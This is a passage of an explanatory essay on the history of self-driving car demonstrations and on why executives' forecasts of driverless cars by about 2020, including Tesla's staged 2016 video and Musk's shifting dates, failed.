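Most people could only read about these test cars, but in October 2015 a Tesla software update called Autopilot let owners of recent Model S cars try something similar. Fehrenbacher (2015), in *These are Tesla’s new autopilot features*, reported that the car could steer within its lane, change lanes on highways and park parallel to the kerb. Adaptive cruise control handled the speed. This was Level 2 driver assistance, so the owner still had to watch the road.

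The Tesla's hardware was modest compared with Google's. GPS World lists a forward radar, one forward-looking camera and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which detected objects within 16 feet, or about one car length. Roughly, the camera found the lane lines, the radar measured the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the ultrasonic sensors detected anything close alongside. A vehicle approaching from behind 20 mph faster than the Tesla would cover 16 feet in about half a second, so the driver had to check the mirrors before requesting a lane change. The safety driver in Dickmanns's Mercedes had to do the same in 1995.

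Yet on a clear highway, the experience felt close to being driven. Highways have few surprises, and a car that keeps its lane and its distance does nearly everything a passenger would notice. Jason Harper, a motoring journalist, had a similar experience in January 2015 in a prototype Audi on a 560-mile trip from Silicon Valley to Las Vegas. In *Audi's self-driving car* (Harper and Smith, 2015), he describes himself as a driver with control issues who did not really trust technology. When the Audi first approached a slow minivan, he tensed with his foot over the brake, but the car changed lanes smoothly and passed it. He relaxed, then got bored, and soon he was turning round to chat to the engineers and pressing both hands against the side window to surprise other drivers, and by the end of the trip he called himself a believer.

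Harper could infer little from his boredom except that the car had not made an error lately. If a highway system makes a dangerous mistake every 500 miles on average and its owner uses it for 30 miles a day, the owner will typically go more than two weeks without seeing one. Hardly anyone would stay suspicious for that long, yet the system would still be far too dangerous to leave unsupervised. Harper noted that if another car careened towards the Audi, it could only slow down, and he would have to steer clear.

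### The Tesla video of October 2016

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full autonomy, including eight cameras in place of one, according to Popular Science's *All Tesla Models Will Be Able to Drive Themselves*. That month it released a video in which a Model X drives from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto and then parks itself. According to a caption, the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons: "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the car had driven with "no human input at all".

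In July 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, testified about how the company had made the video. Reuters reported the testimony the following January in *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (Jin, 2023). Elluswamy said the team had chosen the route in advance and used a three-dimensional map of it. During test runs, drivers had taken control. While the team was trying to show that the car could park with nobody in it, a test car crashed into a fence in Tesla's parking lot. The car in the video stopped at red lights and set off again on green, which customers' cars could not do at the time.

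Elluswamy said the video's purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system." Companies often show prototypes, and this would have been a fair defence if Tesla had labelled the system as one. Google's description of its taco video had at least mentioned the programmed route, but Tesla's caption was in the present tense and omitted the map and the failed runs. Tesla released the video in the same month that it began selling the new hardware. Fortune (2023) notes that neither Tesla nor Musk publicly mentioned the mistakes.

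Nothing in the reported testimony contradicts the caption's literal claim. The car may well have driven the whole route in the take that Tesla used. Even if it did, the video shows only that the car drove this route once, and many viewers would have taken it as evidence about a car they could buy.

In a demonstration the same month, a truck equipped by Otto, a start-up that Uber had bought that summer, carried about 50,000 cans of Budweiser some 120 miles down Interstate 25 in Colorado while its driver sat in the sleeper berth behind the front seats. Travelling at highway speed with an empty driver's seat was new for a commercial delivery. But the computer drove only on the freeway, and the driver, who was a few steps away, handled the roads at either end. Police also escorted the truck.

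### How a showcase is selected

Companies can make a demonstration look better than everyday performance in several ways, none of which requires faking anything.

A company can choose roads that suit its car. Before the Las Vegas test, Google told Nevada that roundabouts were particularly challenging, and the route had none. The head of the state's motor vehicle department wrote to colleagues that they could not fail an applicant who had admitted being unable to drive round a traffic circle. A company can also rehearse the route. Audi's engineers had driven Harper's route at least six times before he did, which gave them opportunities to find and fix problems.

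Google told Nevada that its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog. A test in Las Vegas in May was unlikely to involve any of these conditions. Audi's system worked only by day and in favourable conditions.

If a car completes a route one time in ten, a team that keeps trying will eventually get a perfect run. The audience can't tell this car from one that succeeds every time unless the team also reports the failed attempts.

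Editing can hide problems that a live audience would see. A film crew can drop a bad take, begin the video after an awkward start or end it before the car reaches the parking lot.

With a safety driver aboard, a company can demonstrate a car that would be too dangerous to run alone. If the driver takes over to prevent a crash, the demonstration is only briefly interrupted, and the intervention may later be counted in the 1% of driving done by a human.

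When a company chooses the route and weather for a test, the result applies only to similar conditions. The company can be open about this and still have something valuable, such as a taxi service that works only in a sunny, well-mapped suburb. Hidden retries and editing do more damage because outsiders then cannot tell how well the car drives even under those conditions.

By this standard, the DARPA races were better evidence than most of the showcases that followed, even though the robots were much worse drivers. DARPA set the date and the course, and each robot got one start in front of the press. Everyone could see the robots fail in 2004, but a film of only Sandstorm's first seven miles would have made it look as if the robot could drive itself across the desert.

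## Who predicted driverless cars by about 2020, and how did the predictions turn out?

Many of the people who staged the demonstrations also predicted when driverless cars would arrive, as did their competitors, and most of the dates fell between 2017 and 2021. The table lists 13 of the best-known forecasts, each scored by what an ordinary newspaper reader of the time would have expected to see by the due date.

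| Who | When | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | You can "count on one hand the number of years" until people experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Missed, but met on a loose reading |
| Nissan | August 2013 | "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" | 2020 | Missed |
| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Missed |
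| Chris Urmson, Google | October 2015 | A self-driving car to buy in about four years | 2019 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| BMW, Intel and Mobileye | July 2016 | "highly and fully automated driving into series production" | 2021 | Missed |
| Ford | August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable" car with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Missed |
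| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Business Insider | 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Missed, but probably met on its own definition |
| Honda | 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | Three months late |
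| General Motors | November 2017 | Robotaxis at large scale in "the most complex environments" | 2019 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | A million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |

On this reading, none of the 13 predictions came true on time, but some of the speakers could fairly object that they had promised less than people thought.

### What Brin, Urmson and Nissan promised

Brin was speaking at Google, where California's governor had come to sign a bill allowing tests of driverless cars on public roads. He expected a broad group of Google employees to try the cars within a year and the general public to get the technology "several years after that", the Mountain View Voice reported. He described a car that would drop you off and then fetch somebody else, and he listed the blind and the drunk among its future passengers. He seems to have used "experience" to mean riding in a car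 that needs no driver. The public could not do that by September 2017. Waymo began offering driverless taxi rides to the public in 2020.

Brin's word "experience" made his prediction easy to meet, though. Krisher (2016) reports in *Most Lyft rides will be in autonomous cars in 5 years* that by September 2016 Uber was starting to carry passengers around Pittsburgh in autonomous cars with a human backup driver. Those passengers experienced a self-driving car in some sense, a year before Brin's deadline. His phrase "several years after" 2013 could also easily mean 2020, which would make him right about the public, at least in part of Arizona.

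Urmson made his forecast at a press day where Google let journalists ride in its prototypes. When someone asked him when people might be able to buy such a car, he indicated about four years, according to Levin (2015), in *Google’s self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*. He said he had a 12-year-old son and "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license," which Californians can get at 16. He was answering a question about a date, though he might say that he was only describing a goal. Nobody could buy the car in 2019.

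Nissan promised to "be ready with" its cars, which is weaker than promising to sell them, and it used a brand name, Autonomous Drive, instead of a definition. Its press release (Nissan, 2013) described a test car that could keep or change lanes on a highway and avoid collisions without a map. The phrase "less input from the driver" sounds like driver assistance, but the release also offered "true independence and mobility for all" to old and disabled people, and a car that needs a driver gives no independence to someone who cannot drive. Journalists took the stronger meaning, and *Nissan to have self-driving car on market in 2020* (2013) reported that motorists could leave the computers "fully in charge" as early as 2020.

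Eleven months later Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, explained the steps he had in mind. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nissan's driverless car?* lists them as automated lane control and help in highway traffic in 2016, lane changes in 2018, and city intersections before the end of the decade, all with a driver who remained in control. He now said that self-driving cars "remain a long way from commercial reality". This forecast was much more sensible than the one people remembered, but Nissan still missed the last step. In 2020 its customers still had to handle city intersections themselves.

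### The promises for 2021

Levin wrote that when Urmson made his remark, most car executives were predicting that a commercial autonomous car was at least a decade away. Within a year, several carmakers had promised one for 2021.

BMW, the chipmaker Intel and the camera company Mobileye made the first of these predictions. Their joint release, from BMW Group (2016), covered everything from "eyes off" driving, which it called Level 3, to "driver off", which it called Level 5 and defined as having no human driver inside. SAE International's Level 5 means driving anywhere a person could, so a robotaxi confined to one district would be Level 5 under the release's definition but Level 4 under SAE's. The promise was broad enough that an eyes-off system for traffic jams would have met part of it, but BMW did not have one on sale in 2021. The release ended with a standard legal warning that readers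 "should not place undue reliance on these statements."

Ford's promise was the most precise of the group, and so the easiest to check. Its press release, reprinted by Electrek (2016), gave a year, an automation level and a production volume. Ford would remove the steering wheel and pedals, start with ride hailing and sell to consumers later (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). Raj Nair, Ford's chief technical officer, explained that his engineers had not found a way to keep a human driver engaged and ready to take over. Google had reached the same conclusion with its own employees. Dillon Blake of the consulting firm Runzheimer warned that Ford's approach was like going "all in" in Las Vegas, whereas a company working in steps can adjust along the way.

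Ford's promise can also be read more narrowly. An undated Ford page, *Looking Further*, says the car would operate "within geo-fenced areas", meaning inside boundaries chosen by the company. That task is far easier than "fully autonomous" suggests, and Waymo later managed something like it. But Ford did not have a driverless service in even one such area in 2021, so the forecast failed even on this reading. A 2021 look-back by Gizmodo Australia lists Ford's robotaxi forecast among those that had not come true, along with Lyft's and Baidu's.

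The Lyft forecast is odd because it covered the company's rides across the whole country, yet its technical assumptions were modest. Krisher reported that Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder and president, expected the first autonomous cars to drive at around 25 mph, in limited areas and only in good weather. Zimmer told *Time* that an autonomous car could already do some trips, "whether it's just on this street" or in perfect weather, according to Ince in *Lyft Cofounder Lays Out His Vision of the Driverless Future*. People also take taxis in the rain and to places outside the limited areas, so for the forecast to come true, the restrictions had to more or less disappear within five years, and Lyft had to get enough cars.

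In *Lyft Co-Founder*, Zimmer went further and predicted that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025. Lyft also predicted in its slides that it would provide a billion rides a year in electric autonomous cars by the same date. Brooks cites an estimate that Waymo had about 1,800 driverless cars in August 2025. To provide a billion rides a year, each of those cars would have had to carry passengers about 1,500 times a day.

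### General Motors and the word "if"

General Motors gave investors a date of 2019. Its president, Dan Ammann, said the company would be ready then "if we continue on our current rate of change" (Sage and Lienert, 2017, *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in U.S. cities in 2019*). He added that the cars would also have to be safe enough, and that the "bar is very high" (Vanian, 2017, *GM Plans to Debut Self-Driving Cars for Ride-Sharing in 2019*).

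It is fair to judge GM on the 2019 date, although the forecast, read literally, is nearly impossible to falsify. If GM was not ready by then, the rate of change had presumably not continued. But the company was also telling investors that each car could eventually earn several hundred thousand dollars and that a ride might cost less than $1 a mile by 2025, and a company is unlikely to build a business case on a date it regards as purely hypothetical.

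The same week, GM's Cruise subsidiary showed its test cars to reporters in San Francisco. The cars drove cautiously through busy streets and had trouble with double-parked vehicles and traffic cones. In 2019 Cruise backed away from its planned paid service. It later ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, but GM disbanded it in December 2024.

### Ten million self-driving cars

Business Insider's forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer with "limited or no driver interaction", according to The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road by 2020*. That definition included driver assistance of the kind that Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti already sold. Business Insider didn't expect fully autonomous cars until 2019, and even those would have a person behind the wheel for legal reasons. It expected cars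 with no driver to remain rare until well after 2020.

The 10 million forecast probably came true on that definition, because carmakers added such features quickly, though "limited" is vague enough to justify almost any count. The forecast for 2019 was wrong. Gizmodo Australia notes that Business Insider had meant cars able to deal with "the entire range of on-road scenarios", and that by 2020 the site was suggesting total autonomy could be decades away.

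Forecasts soon omitted the definition. In February 2017 the World Economic Forum (2017) predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 without saying what counted as one. An earlier Business Insider article, *Self-Driving Cars Will Really Take Off In 5 Years*, had cited the research firm Frost & Sullivan's estimate of about 180,000 self-driving cars shipped worldwide by 2020. The later figure is about 55 times as large. The technology had not improved that much between the two forecasts, so most of the difference presumably comes from what each firm was counting.

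### How Tesla's date kept moving

Musk has forecast full autonomy many times, and his dates have kept slipping. In September 2014 he thought the technology for a fully autonomous car was five or six years away. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reported that by December 2015 his estimate was two years. In May 2017 he said that a driver would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, and in November 2018 that full self-driving would come the next year. Every year from 2019 to 2023, he forecast some version of it by the end of that year.

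Between December 2015 and July 2023, the predicted date moved from the end of 2017 to the end of 2023, slipping by roughly nine and a half months per year. Someone who heard only the latest forecast would have thought Tesla was close to full autonomy, but by about 2019 the record of earlier forecasts was reason enough to discount it.

In December 2015 Musk forecast that the technology itself would be ready, by which he meant a car less likely than a person to have an accident. He thought regulators would need another year, or five or more in some places. Even allowing for that delay, the forecast was wrong, because in late 2026 the system that Tesla sells to private owners is still Level 2 and they have to supervise it.

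Tesla's failure to complete the coast-to-coast drive on time is more telling, because the promise should have been easy to keep. Fortune (2016) reported it from Musk's call about Tesla's new hardware, and the words "without the need for a single touch" come from Reuters' *Tesla says self driving hardware to be built into all its cars*. Tesla needed only one successful trip and could have chosen the conditions and retried until it got one. Delphi's Audi had already driven itself for 99% of a similar journey. If a company cannot produce a demonstration on time, the product meant to follow it is probably a long way off.

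In April 2019 Musk told investors that he felt "very confident predicting" Tesla robotaxis for the following year, though he said regulators would keep them from operating everywhere. Some experts thought that Tesla was overselling its technology, according to *Elon Musk promises fleet of 1 million Tesla ‘robotaxis’ in 2020*. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies who was not pessimistic about the field, offered to eat Tesla's million robotaxis if they were on the road in 2020, and Brooks agreed to join him. Tesla had no robotaxis on the road that year. Its robotaxi service began in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and by November 2026 it was operating without one in several cities in Texas and Florida.

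Musk's claim changed slightly over time. In February 2019 he promised that the cars would be "feature complete" that year, meaning they would attempt every part of a journey, from finding you in a parking lot to dropping you at your destination. A car could do all of that and still make a dangerous mistake every 50 miles. Unlike Ghosn, who had kept his date but promised less, Musk mostly repeated the same claim with later dates. People were still debating in June 2026 whether Tesla's system was "effectively" Level 4, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026).

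### Eighteen forecasts and no hits

Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts by major executives, collected in 2017, and he scored it again on 1 January 2026. Eighteen were due by 2025. None of these came true by its date, and he counts none as having come true since.

Brooks does not count a car with remote helpers as driverless in the sense the executives meant, and by this strict standard no current robotaxi service can fulfil their forecasts. The companies don't advertise how often their cars call for help, but Brooks says the general belief is that it happens every few miles.

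SAE International's definition of Level 4 allows remote assistance, so by that definition Brooks's second finding looks too harsh. An executive's forecast of driverless taxis in some American city by 2020 would be better described as late than as unfulfilled. The first finding barely depends on the definition, because Ford and BMW promised vehicles of their own, and Waymo's don't fulfill those promises.

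Eighteen misses out of 18 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the executives had watched the same demonstrations and were competing for the same investors and engineers, so their errors were far from independent. Brooks also presents the chart as a reminder of how strong the hype was, which gave him a reason to include bold forecasts and leave out dull ones. The tally is therefore much better evidence about confident executives in the mid-2010s than about everyone else who gave a date.

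Brad Templeton, who had worked on Google's cars in their early years, was much kinder. In *2019 Results for the Autonomous Car Industry*, he recalls that most people he heard from in 2010 were forecasting 2020. He considers them fairly accurate if they meant the first commercial service, which he expected from Waymo the following year. He thinks they were wrong only if they meant robocars everywhere, or a car that you could buy and use in most cities, and that the people who predicted this either knew little about the technology or were dreaming of much more advanced AI. This is too generous to the experts, because Urmson, who directed Google's project and knew the technology as well as anyone, gave his four-year forecast when asked about buying a self-driving car.

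### The cautious forecasters

Dean Pomerleau, who crossed America in the self-steering minivan in 1995, recalled 20 years later that he and his colleagues had expected fully autonomous driving in "10–20 years". In 2015 he thought that commercially available autonomous vehicles were "still probably five or 10 years" away, Carnegie Mellon University reported. The first forecast meant 2015 at the latest and was wrong. The second, for 2020 to 2025, was right about taxis but wrong about cars for sale, so like Brin's it was correct only on a favourable reading. Pomerleau had seen where his own program failed, and had argued since the 1990s that autonomy would come gradually, as carmakers added one ability at a time.

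In *When can this happen?*, a page he seems to have begun around 2008, Templeton thought robocars were possible by 2020 if an American president made them a national goal, as Kennedy had done with the Moon. Otherwise he would not commit himself. He expected computing power to keep doubling but found progress in machine vision algorithms much harder to predict. He also worried that the public would have to tolerate some deaths and might turn against the cars for decades after a hacking attack or a pile-up. No president made the pledge, but Waymo launched a limited service in 2020 with private money, so he was too pessimistic about what such a service would need.

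Templeton was more exact later, when the journalist Lee Gomes suggested in *Slate* that autonomous cars might never be viable. In a passage quoted by Afflictor, Templeton replied that robocars that could drive almost everywhere "are not coming this decade, but nor are they many decades away". He thought less capable ones would probably arrive in the 2010s. Both predictions for that decade were correct, the second only just, since Waymo was running some cars without safety drivers in Arizona by the end of 2019. Templeton treated driving almost everywhere and driving in some places as separate problems with separate dates, while most of the forecasts in the table give one date for both.

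Timothy Carone, a professor at Notre Dame, told Krisher in September 2016 that Zimmer was too optimistic and that cars able to carry people on their own were at least a decade away. He predicted that in the meantime people in remote centres would each watch many cars and take control when a car met a situation it could not handle, much as the military flies drones. He was wrong about the decade unless you adopt Brooks's definition. His prediction about remote centres was very good for 2016, although today's staff mostly advise the cars rather than drive them. Carone had seen that a company could put driverless cars on the road before they could handle every situation, as long as people could help remotely.

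The best forecast of the period may be one from the consulting firm McKinsey in 2017, quoted by Gizmodo Australia. McKinsey wrote that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years and that companies would at first restrict them to particular uses and places. It also said that checking the cars could take years, because they would have to encounter many uncommon situations. All of this happened. Honda's forecast of the same year was nearly as good, and it succeeded partly because it predicted only a Level 3 car, which would still hand control back to its driver.

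Musk, like the more cautious forecasters, knew that rare situations would be difficult. He described the problem in the same December 2015 interview in which he promised complete autonomy in two years. He was talking about George Hotz, a hacker who had built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," Musk told Korosec. He had turned down a bet on whether Hotz's system could keep its lane for the length of one Los Angeles freeway, because he suspected that it could but would still fail on other roads. Two thousand lines of code would not cover what he called the world's "8 billion corner cases." Because of the same difficulty, McKinsey expected years of checking after the technology was ready for testing. Musk thought that Tesla already had all the pieces, and that thousands of people would need two years to refine them and make them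 work everywhere.

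## Why did good demonstrations lead to bad dates?

Few forecasters explained how they had got from a demonstration to a date. Most of them seem to have relied on some version of this argument:

1. The car handled this drive.
2. The drive was typical of driving.
3. The work that remains is more of the same.
4. Progress will continue at its recent pace.
5. Therefore the car will be ready by a certain year.

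### Testing the argument

The first premise was usually true, though the vehicles often had help. *RoboTruckers*, a draft book chapter by Karen Levy (2021), reports that the truck that carried beer down a Colorado freeway in 2016 travelled with four state patrol cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks.

Premise 2 failed even for a company that avoided easy roads. Google's founders chose their ten 100-mile routes to be tricky, and a run did not count if the driver tapped the brakes. The routes included Market Street in San Francisco and the switchbacks of Lombard Street. Naughton's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes a *New Yorker* article reporting that Urmson thought a drive through the middle of the city would be hard to game. But a hard route need not be a typical one, because the founders could find steep hills and narrow streets on a map but not events such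 as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

Google's team had run into a small version of this problem in spring 2009. Its cars seemed to steer well in the first tests, in a concert venue's car park and on an empty runway, but on a public expressway the car wove from side to side. Urmson told Freakonomics Radio that the steering was wandering by a foot or two, and that nobody had noticed on the runway because it was so big.

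Better steering software could fix the weaving, so in that case the remaining work was more of the same, but other problems were of a different kind. MPR News' *Driverless cars not smart enough to handle dumb humans* (2015) describes a Google car that detected an oncoming vehicle approaching a red light too fast and jerked to the right to avoid a collision. The other driver was braking late, as people do, and stopped in time. The Google car needed a better model of how people drive, not a better laser, because it had measured the speed correctly. John Lee, who studies driver safety at the University of Wisconsin, said that people often settle such moments by eye contact, which a driverless car cannot make.

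Some problems appear only once the cars drive well. The academic blog Computational Complexity points out that if a car always stops for people who run in front of it, some people will start running in front of it. A company can't discover this problem in test drives, because people first have to learn how the car behaves.

Waymo also gradually moved to fewer and larger foundation models, which are neural networks trained on very broad data, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Anyone who gave a date in 2012 was therefore unknowingly forecasting how long other researchers would take to invent some of the methods Waymo would later use.

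General Motors stated premise 4 openly when it made its 2019 date for robotaxis conditional on its current rate of change. But a rate of improvement measured on one task does not carry over to a harder one. Stanford's desert robot had one catastrophic failure per mile in December 2004 and one every 20 miles seven months later. If robots had kept improving twentyfold every seven months, they would have gone almost five million miles between failures by the end of 2007. But once robots could manage the desert, DARPA set them the harder task of a city race, and in November 2007 two of the finishers bumped into each other on the way.

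Brooks (2017) uses the term "exponentialism" for the habit of expecting exponential progress to continue. The number of components on a chip kept doubling for fifty years because a chip only has to detect whether a charge is present, so engineers could keep halving the charge without changing the result. Brooks knows of no comparable process that drives progress in AI. He once made this mistake himself. When he ran a laboratory at MIT, he showed sponsors that the memory of a $400 iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, an iPod would have had about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped once people could carry all their music, because they had no reason to pay for more.

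Even if all four premises were true, they would support a date only for when the technology would work, not for when it would be widely used. Brooks notes that many of the cars people bought in 2017 will still be on the road in 2040. He thinks software people have the wrong idea of how fast physical machines spread because a website can change hourly at almost no cost.

### Judging a car as if it were a person

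Brooks argues that premises 2 and 3 seemed so natural because people confuse performance with competence. When we see a person do one thing well, we infer a much wider set of abilities, and we are usually right. If a stranger gives us sensible directions, we may also ask her how to pay on the bus. Someone who can drive a manual car can almost certainly drive an automatic. Brooks had already made this argument in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015).

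A short test is enough to infer a person's general driving ability. An examiner watches a learner for perhaps half an hour and then licenses him for every road in the country. She does not check that he can tell a child from a fire hydrant, or that he will understand a builder who holds up a hand, because any adult who can follow her instructions can do those things too. Nevada's officials gave Google's car a similar test in 2012, over 14 miles. But a self-driving car can have some of these abilities without the others. A program may merge onto a freeway better than most people do and still be unable to handle a row of cones.

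Brooks gives the example of software that correctly labels a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park. A person who could do that could also say roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether you can eat one, but the labelling software of 2017 could not answer either question.

People riding in the car are especially prone to this mistake. Fortune (2016) reported that Urmson told a conference about a Google employee, a Porsche owner, who thought the self-driving project was "stupid" and joined the trial only because he liked gadgets. After riding in the car for a while, he did not want to give it back.

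Brooks's diagnosis explains well what passengers, reporters and probably many investors got wrong, but it fits the engineers poorly because they had seen their cars fail and had published lists of what the cars could not do.

### Was the first step on the right path?

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) opens with the failed forecasts that self-driving cars would arrive in 2020, then describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. One is the "first-step fallacy", a term that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the assumption that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress along a continuous path to real intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

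Mitchell applies the fallacy to general AI, not to driving. It fits driving only loosely, because the DARPA robots did lead to robotaxis, whereas a monkey will never reach the Moon by climbing, however good it gets. Many of the same engineers worked on both, and Google's team began with code licensed from Stanford's Urban Challenge car. The demonstrations were real progress towards robotaxis, but they couldn't show how much work remained.

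The monkey may be a better comparison for full autonomy. *True autonomous cars will never work* (Chesterton, 2019) reported that Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, did not expect cars ever to drive on every road in all weather without help, and said they would always "have restraints". If he is right, improving a taxi service for mapped cities will not eventually produce a car that goes everywhere. But "never" is a bolder forecast than "by 2020", and we can't confirm it from the seven years since.

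Another of Mitchell's fallacies explains more about the dates. People assume that what is easy for them will be easy for a machine, when the reverse is often true. We walk down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone and don't notice how much our brains are doing. An engineer in 2012 who listed what her car still had to learn might have written "work out who goes first" as a single small item, next to "rain", because she had done it without effort since she learned to drive.

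### How long similar projects took

People commit the planning fallacy when they estimate a project's duration from the steps it involves and neglect how long similar projects took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s.

Forecasters of driverless cars could have consulted the record of earlier technologies. Dickmanns's van drove itself along an Autobahn in 1987, and Brooks pointed out in 2017 that thirty years had passed without any deployment. He thought that real deployment might take four to six decades from 1987, which would put it between 2027 and 2047. The US military was also slow to adopt GPS. It began launching the satellites in 1978, first used the system in combat in 1991 and did not generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. As early as 1984, in a warning that Mitchell quotes, the AI researcher Drew McDermott imagined that funding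 for AI might collapse within five years "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll".

The researchers in the 1995 minivan worked the pedals all the way across America, but Brooks writes in his summary of the record that no feet were on the pedals. If a sceptic with four decades in robotics can remember a demonstration as better than it was, it is not surprising that others did too.

This diagnosis has a weakness, because somebody has to choose which projects count as similar. Brooks chose slow ones, and a reader replied under his essay that cars had replaced horse-drawn carriages in less than two decades. That example concerns the spread of a machine that already worked, so it is little guide to how long a prototype takes to become one. Google's engineers could also have argued for counting from 2005 or later, since the vans of the 1980s had neither spinning lasers nor detailed maps. The record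 should still have made a forecast of two to five years look very short, even though it would not have given anyone the right year.

### The experts had just been too pessimistic

The optimists had good reason to distrust this kind of caution, because cautious experts had recently been wrong about driving. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which tasks computers would take over. They placed tasks on a spectrum from those that only require following rules to those that depend on recognising patterns. Arithmetic was at the rules end, and mortgage approval was near it because a credit score predicts fairly well who will repay. Their example for the pattern-recognition end was a driver turning left across traffic.

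A driver faces a mass of sights and sounds from oncoming cars, traffic lights, shop fronts, billboards, trees and police officers. He has to judge the size and position of each and whether it is a hazard. He can do this but cannot explain how, so a programmer has no rules to write down. Levy and Murnane therefore concluded that computers could not easily replace people in jobs like driving.

This view was sensible in 2004, the year of DARPA's disastrous first desert race. Naughton, a newspaper columnist, says he would confidently have given the same answer. In October 2010, Google announced that its cars had been driving themselves around California. In a passage reproduced by Farnam Street, the writer Nicholas Carr says that before the announcement, people had assumed many important skills were beyond computers.

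Levy and Murnane had been more careful than their reputation suggests. They wrote that the task was enormously difficult "at present", and they made an exception for highly structured situations. Google's engineers had added a lot of structure by mapping every road in advance. But hardly anyone remembered the exception, and people drew the general lesson that experts underestimate computers.

Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team that won the 2005 desert race, drew the same lesson from his own mistake. He decided that experts are usually "experts of the past, not the future". He told Freakonomics Radio that Larry Page asked him in 2009 to build a car that could drive itself anywhere in the world. Thrun refused because he thought that putting the desert technology on Market Street would kill somebody. Page kept asking, and finally wanted a technical reason he could give Google's chief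 executive. Thrun could not think of one, and agreed to lead the project.

Thrun was wrong about Market Street, where Waymo's cars now carry passengers. But Page had asked for a car that could drive anywhere in the world, and as of late 2026 nobody has one. Failing to find a reason why something is impossible is a good argument for trying it, but it is almost no help in predicting how long it will take.

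Opinion among economists swung just as far. In 2003, Frank Levy, Richard Murnane and David Autor thought truck driving was safe from automation. Karen Levy reports that ten years later Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who were not selling trucks, put the chance that it would be automated within about two decades at 79%.

The results of Google's tests were also encouraging. Thrun estimated that the car could go about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake. The *New Yorker* article that Naughton quotes implies that the average American driver crashes about once every 250,000 miles. The car therefore needed to get only about five times better, which would take a little over two years if the distance between mistakes doubled every year. This calculation leaves out city streets and rain, and it assumes that people would accept a car that drove only as well as the average driver. Thrun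 said they would never accept the risk as it stood. Still, a forecaster who predicted 2017 from this calculation was at least reasoning from evidence.

### What the forecasters stood to gain

Many forecasters also benefited from predicting early dates, and the evidence is strongest for raising capital. Private investors put about $5 billion into autonomous vehicle companies in the second quarter of 2018, more than in the previous four years combined, according to Karen Levy. The Japanese firm SoftBank put $2.25 billion of that into General Motors' self-driving unit, about half a year after GM had told investors that it would launch robotaxis in 2019. This shows how much money was available to a company that seemed close to launching, though the timing does not prove that the 2019 date attracted the investment.

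Share prices gave listed companies a similar motive. Computational Complexity noted that Tesla was once worth more than half a trillion dollars, about six times GM's value. Nobody can say how much of that value depended on autonomy, but Musk made his forecast of a million robotaxis to investors. Tesla's shares fell sharply after one of its cars, running on Autopilot, hit a highway divider in March 2018 and killed its driver.

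The evidence on hiring is more indirect. In the 2004 desert race, graduate student Anthony Levandowski entered a self-driving motorcycle that had almost no chance of winning. It fell over at the start because he had forgotten to switch on the stabiliser, but the entry still got him noticed, and Google later hired him. A spectacle could evidently help an engineer find a job. A company that announced an exciting date for full autonomy probably also found it easier to attract engineers, though this is a guess.

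The timing of the forecasts reflects companies' fear of being left behind. BMW, Ford and Lyft all made promises for 2021 within about ten weeks of each other in 2016, although most car executives had been predicting a wait of a decade or more the previous autumn. The technology had not advanced sharply that summer, but it is awkward for a company to say 2030 when a rival has just said 2021.

Companies also needed permission to put their cars on the road, and officials have more reason to write rules for a product that is about to arrive than for one that is decades away. Brin made his 2012 forecast at the signing of California's testing law. GM later asked the federal safety regulator to allow up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels or pedals on the road, according to Crooked Timber's *Driving across the uncanny valley*.

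These motives do not always lead to early forecasts. In 2026 Waymo publicly argued that there is no AI shortcut to safe self-driving. Waymo may well be right, but it is also the market leader, and it benefits when people believe that the slow work it has already done is necessary. Axios called the statement partly a "flex".

### Sincere error and promotion

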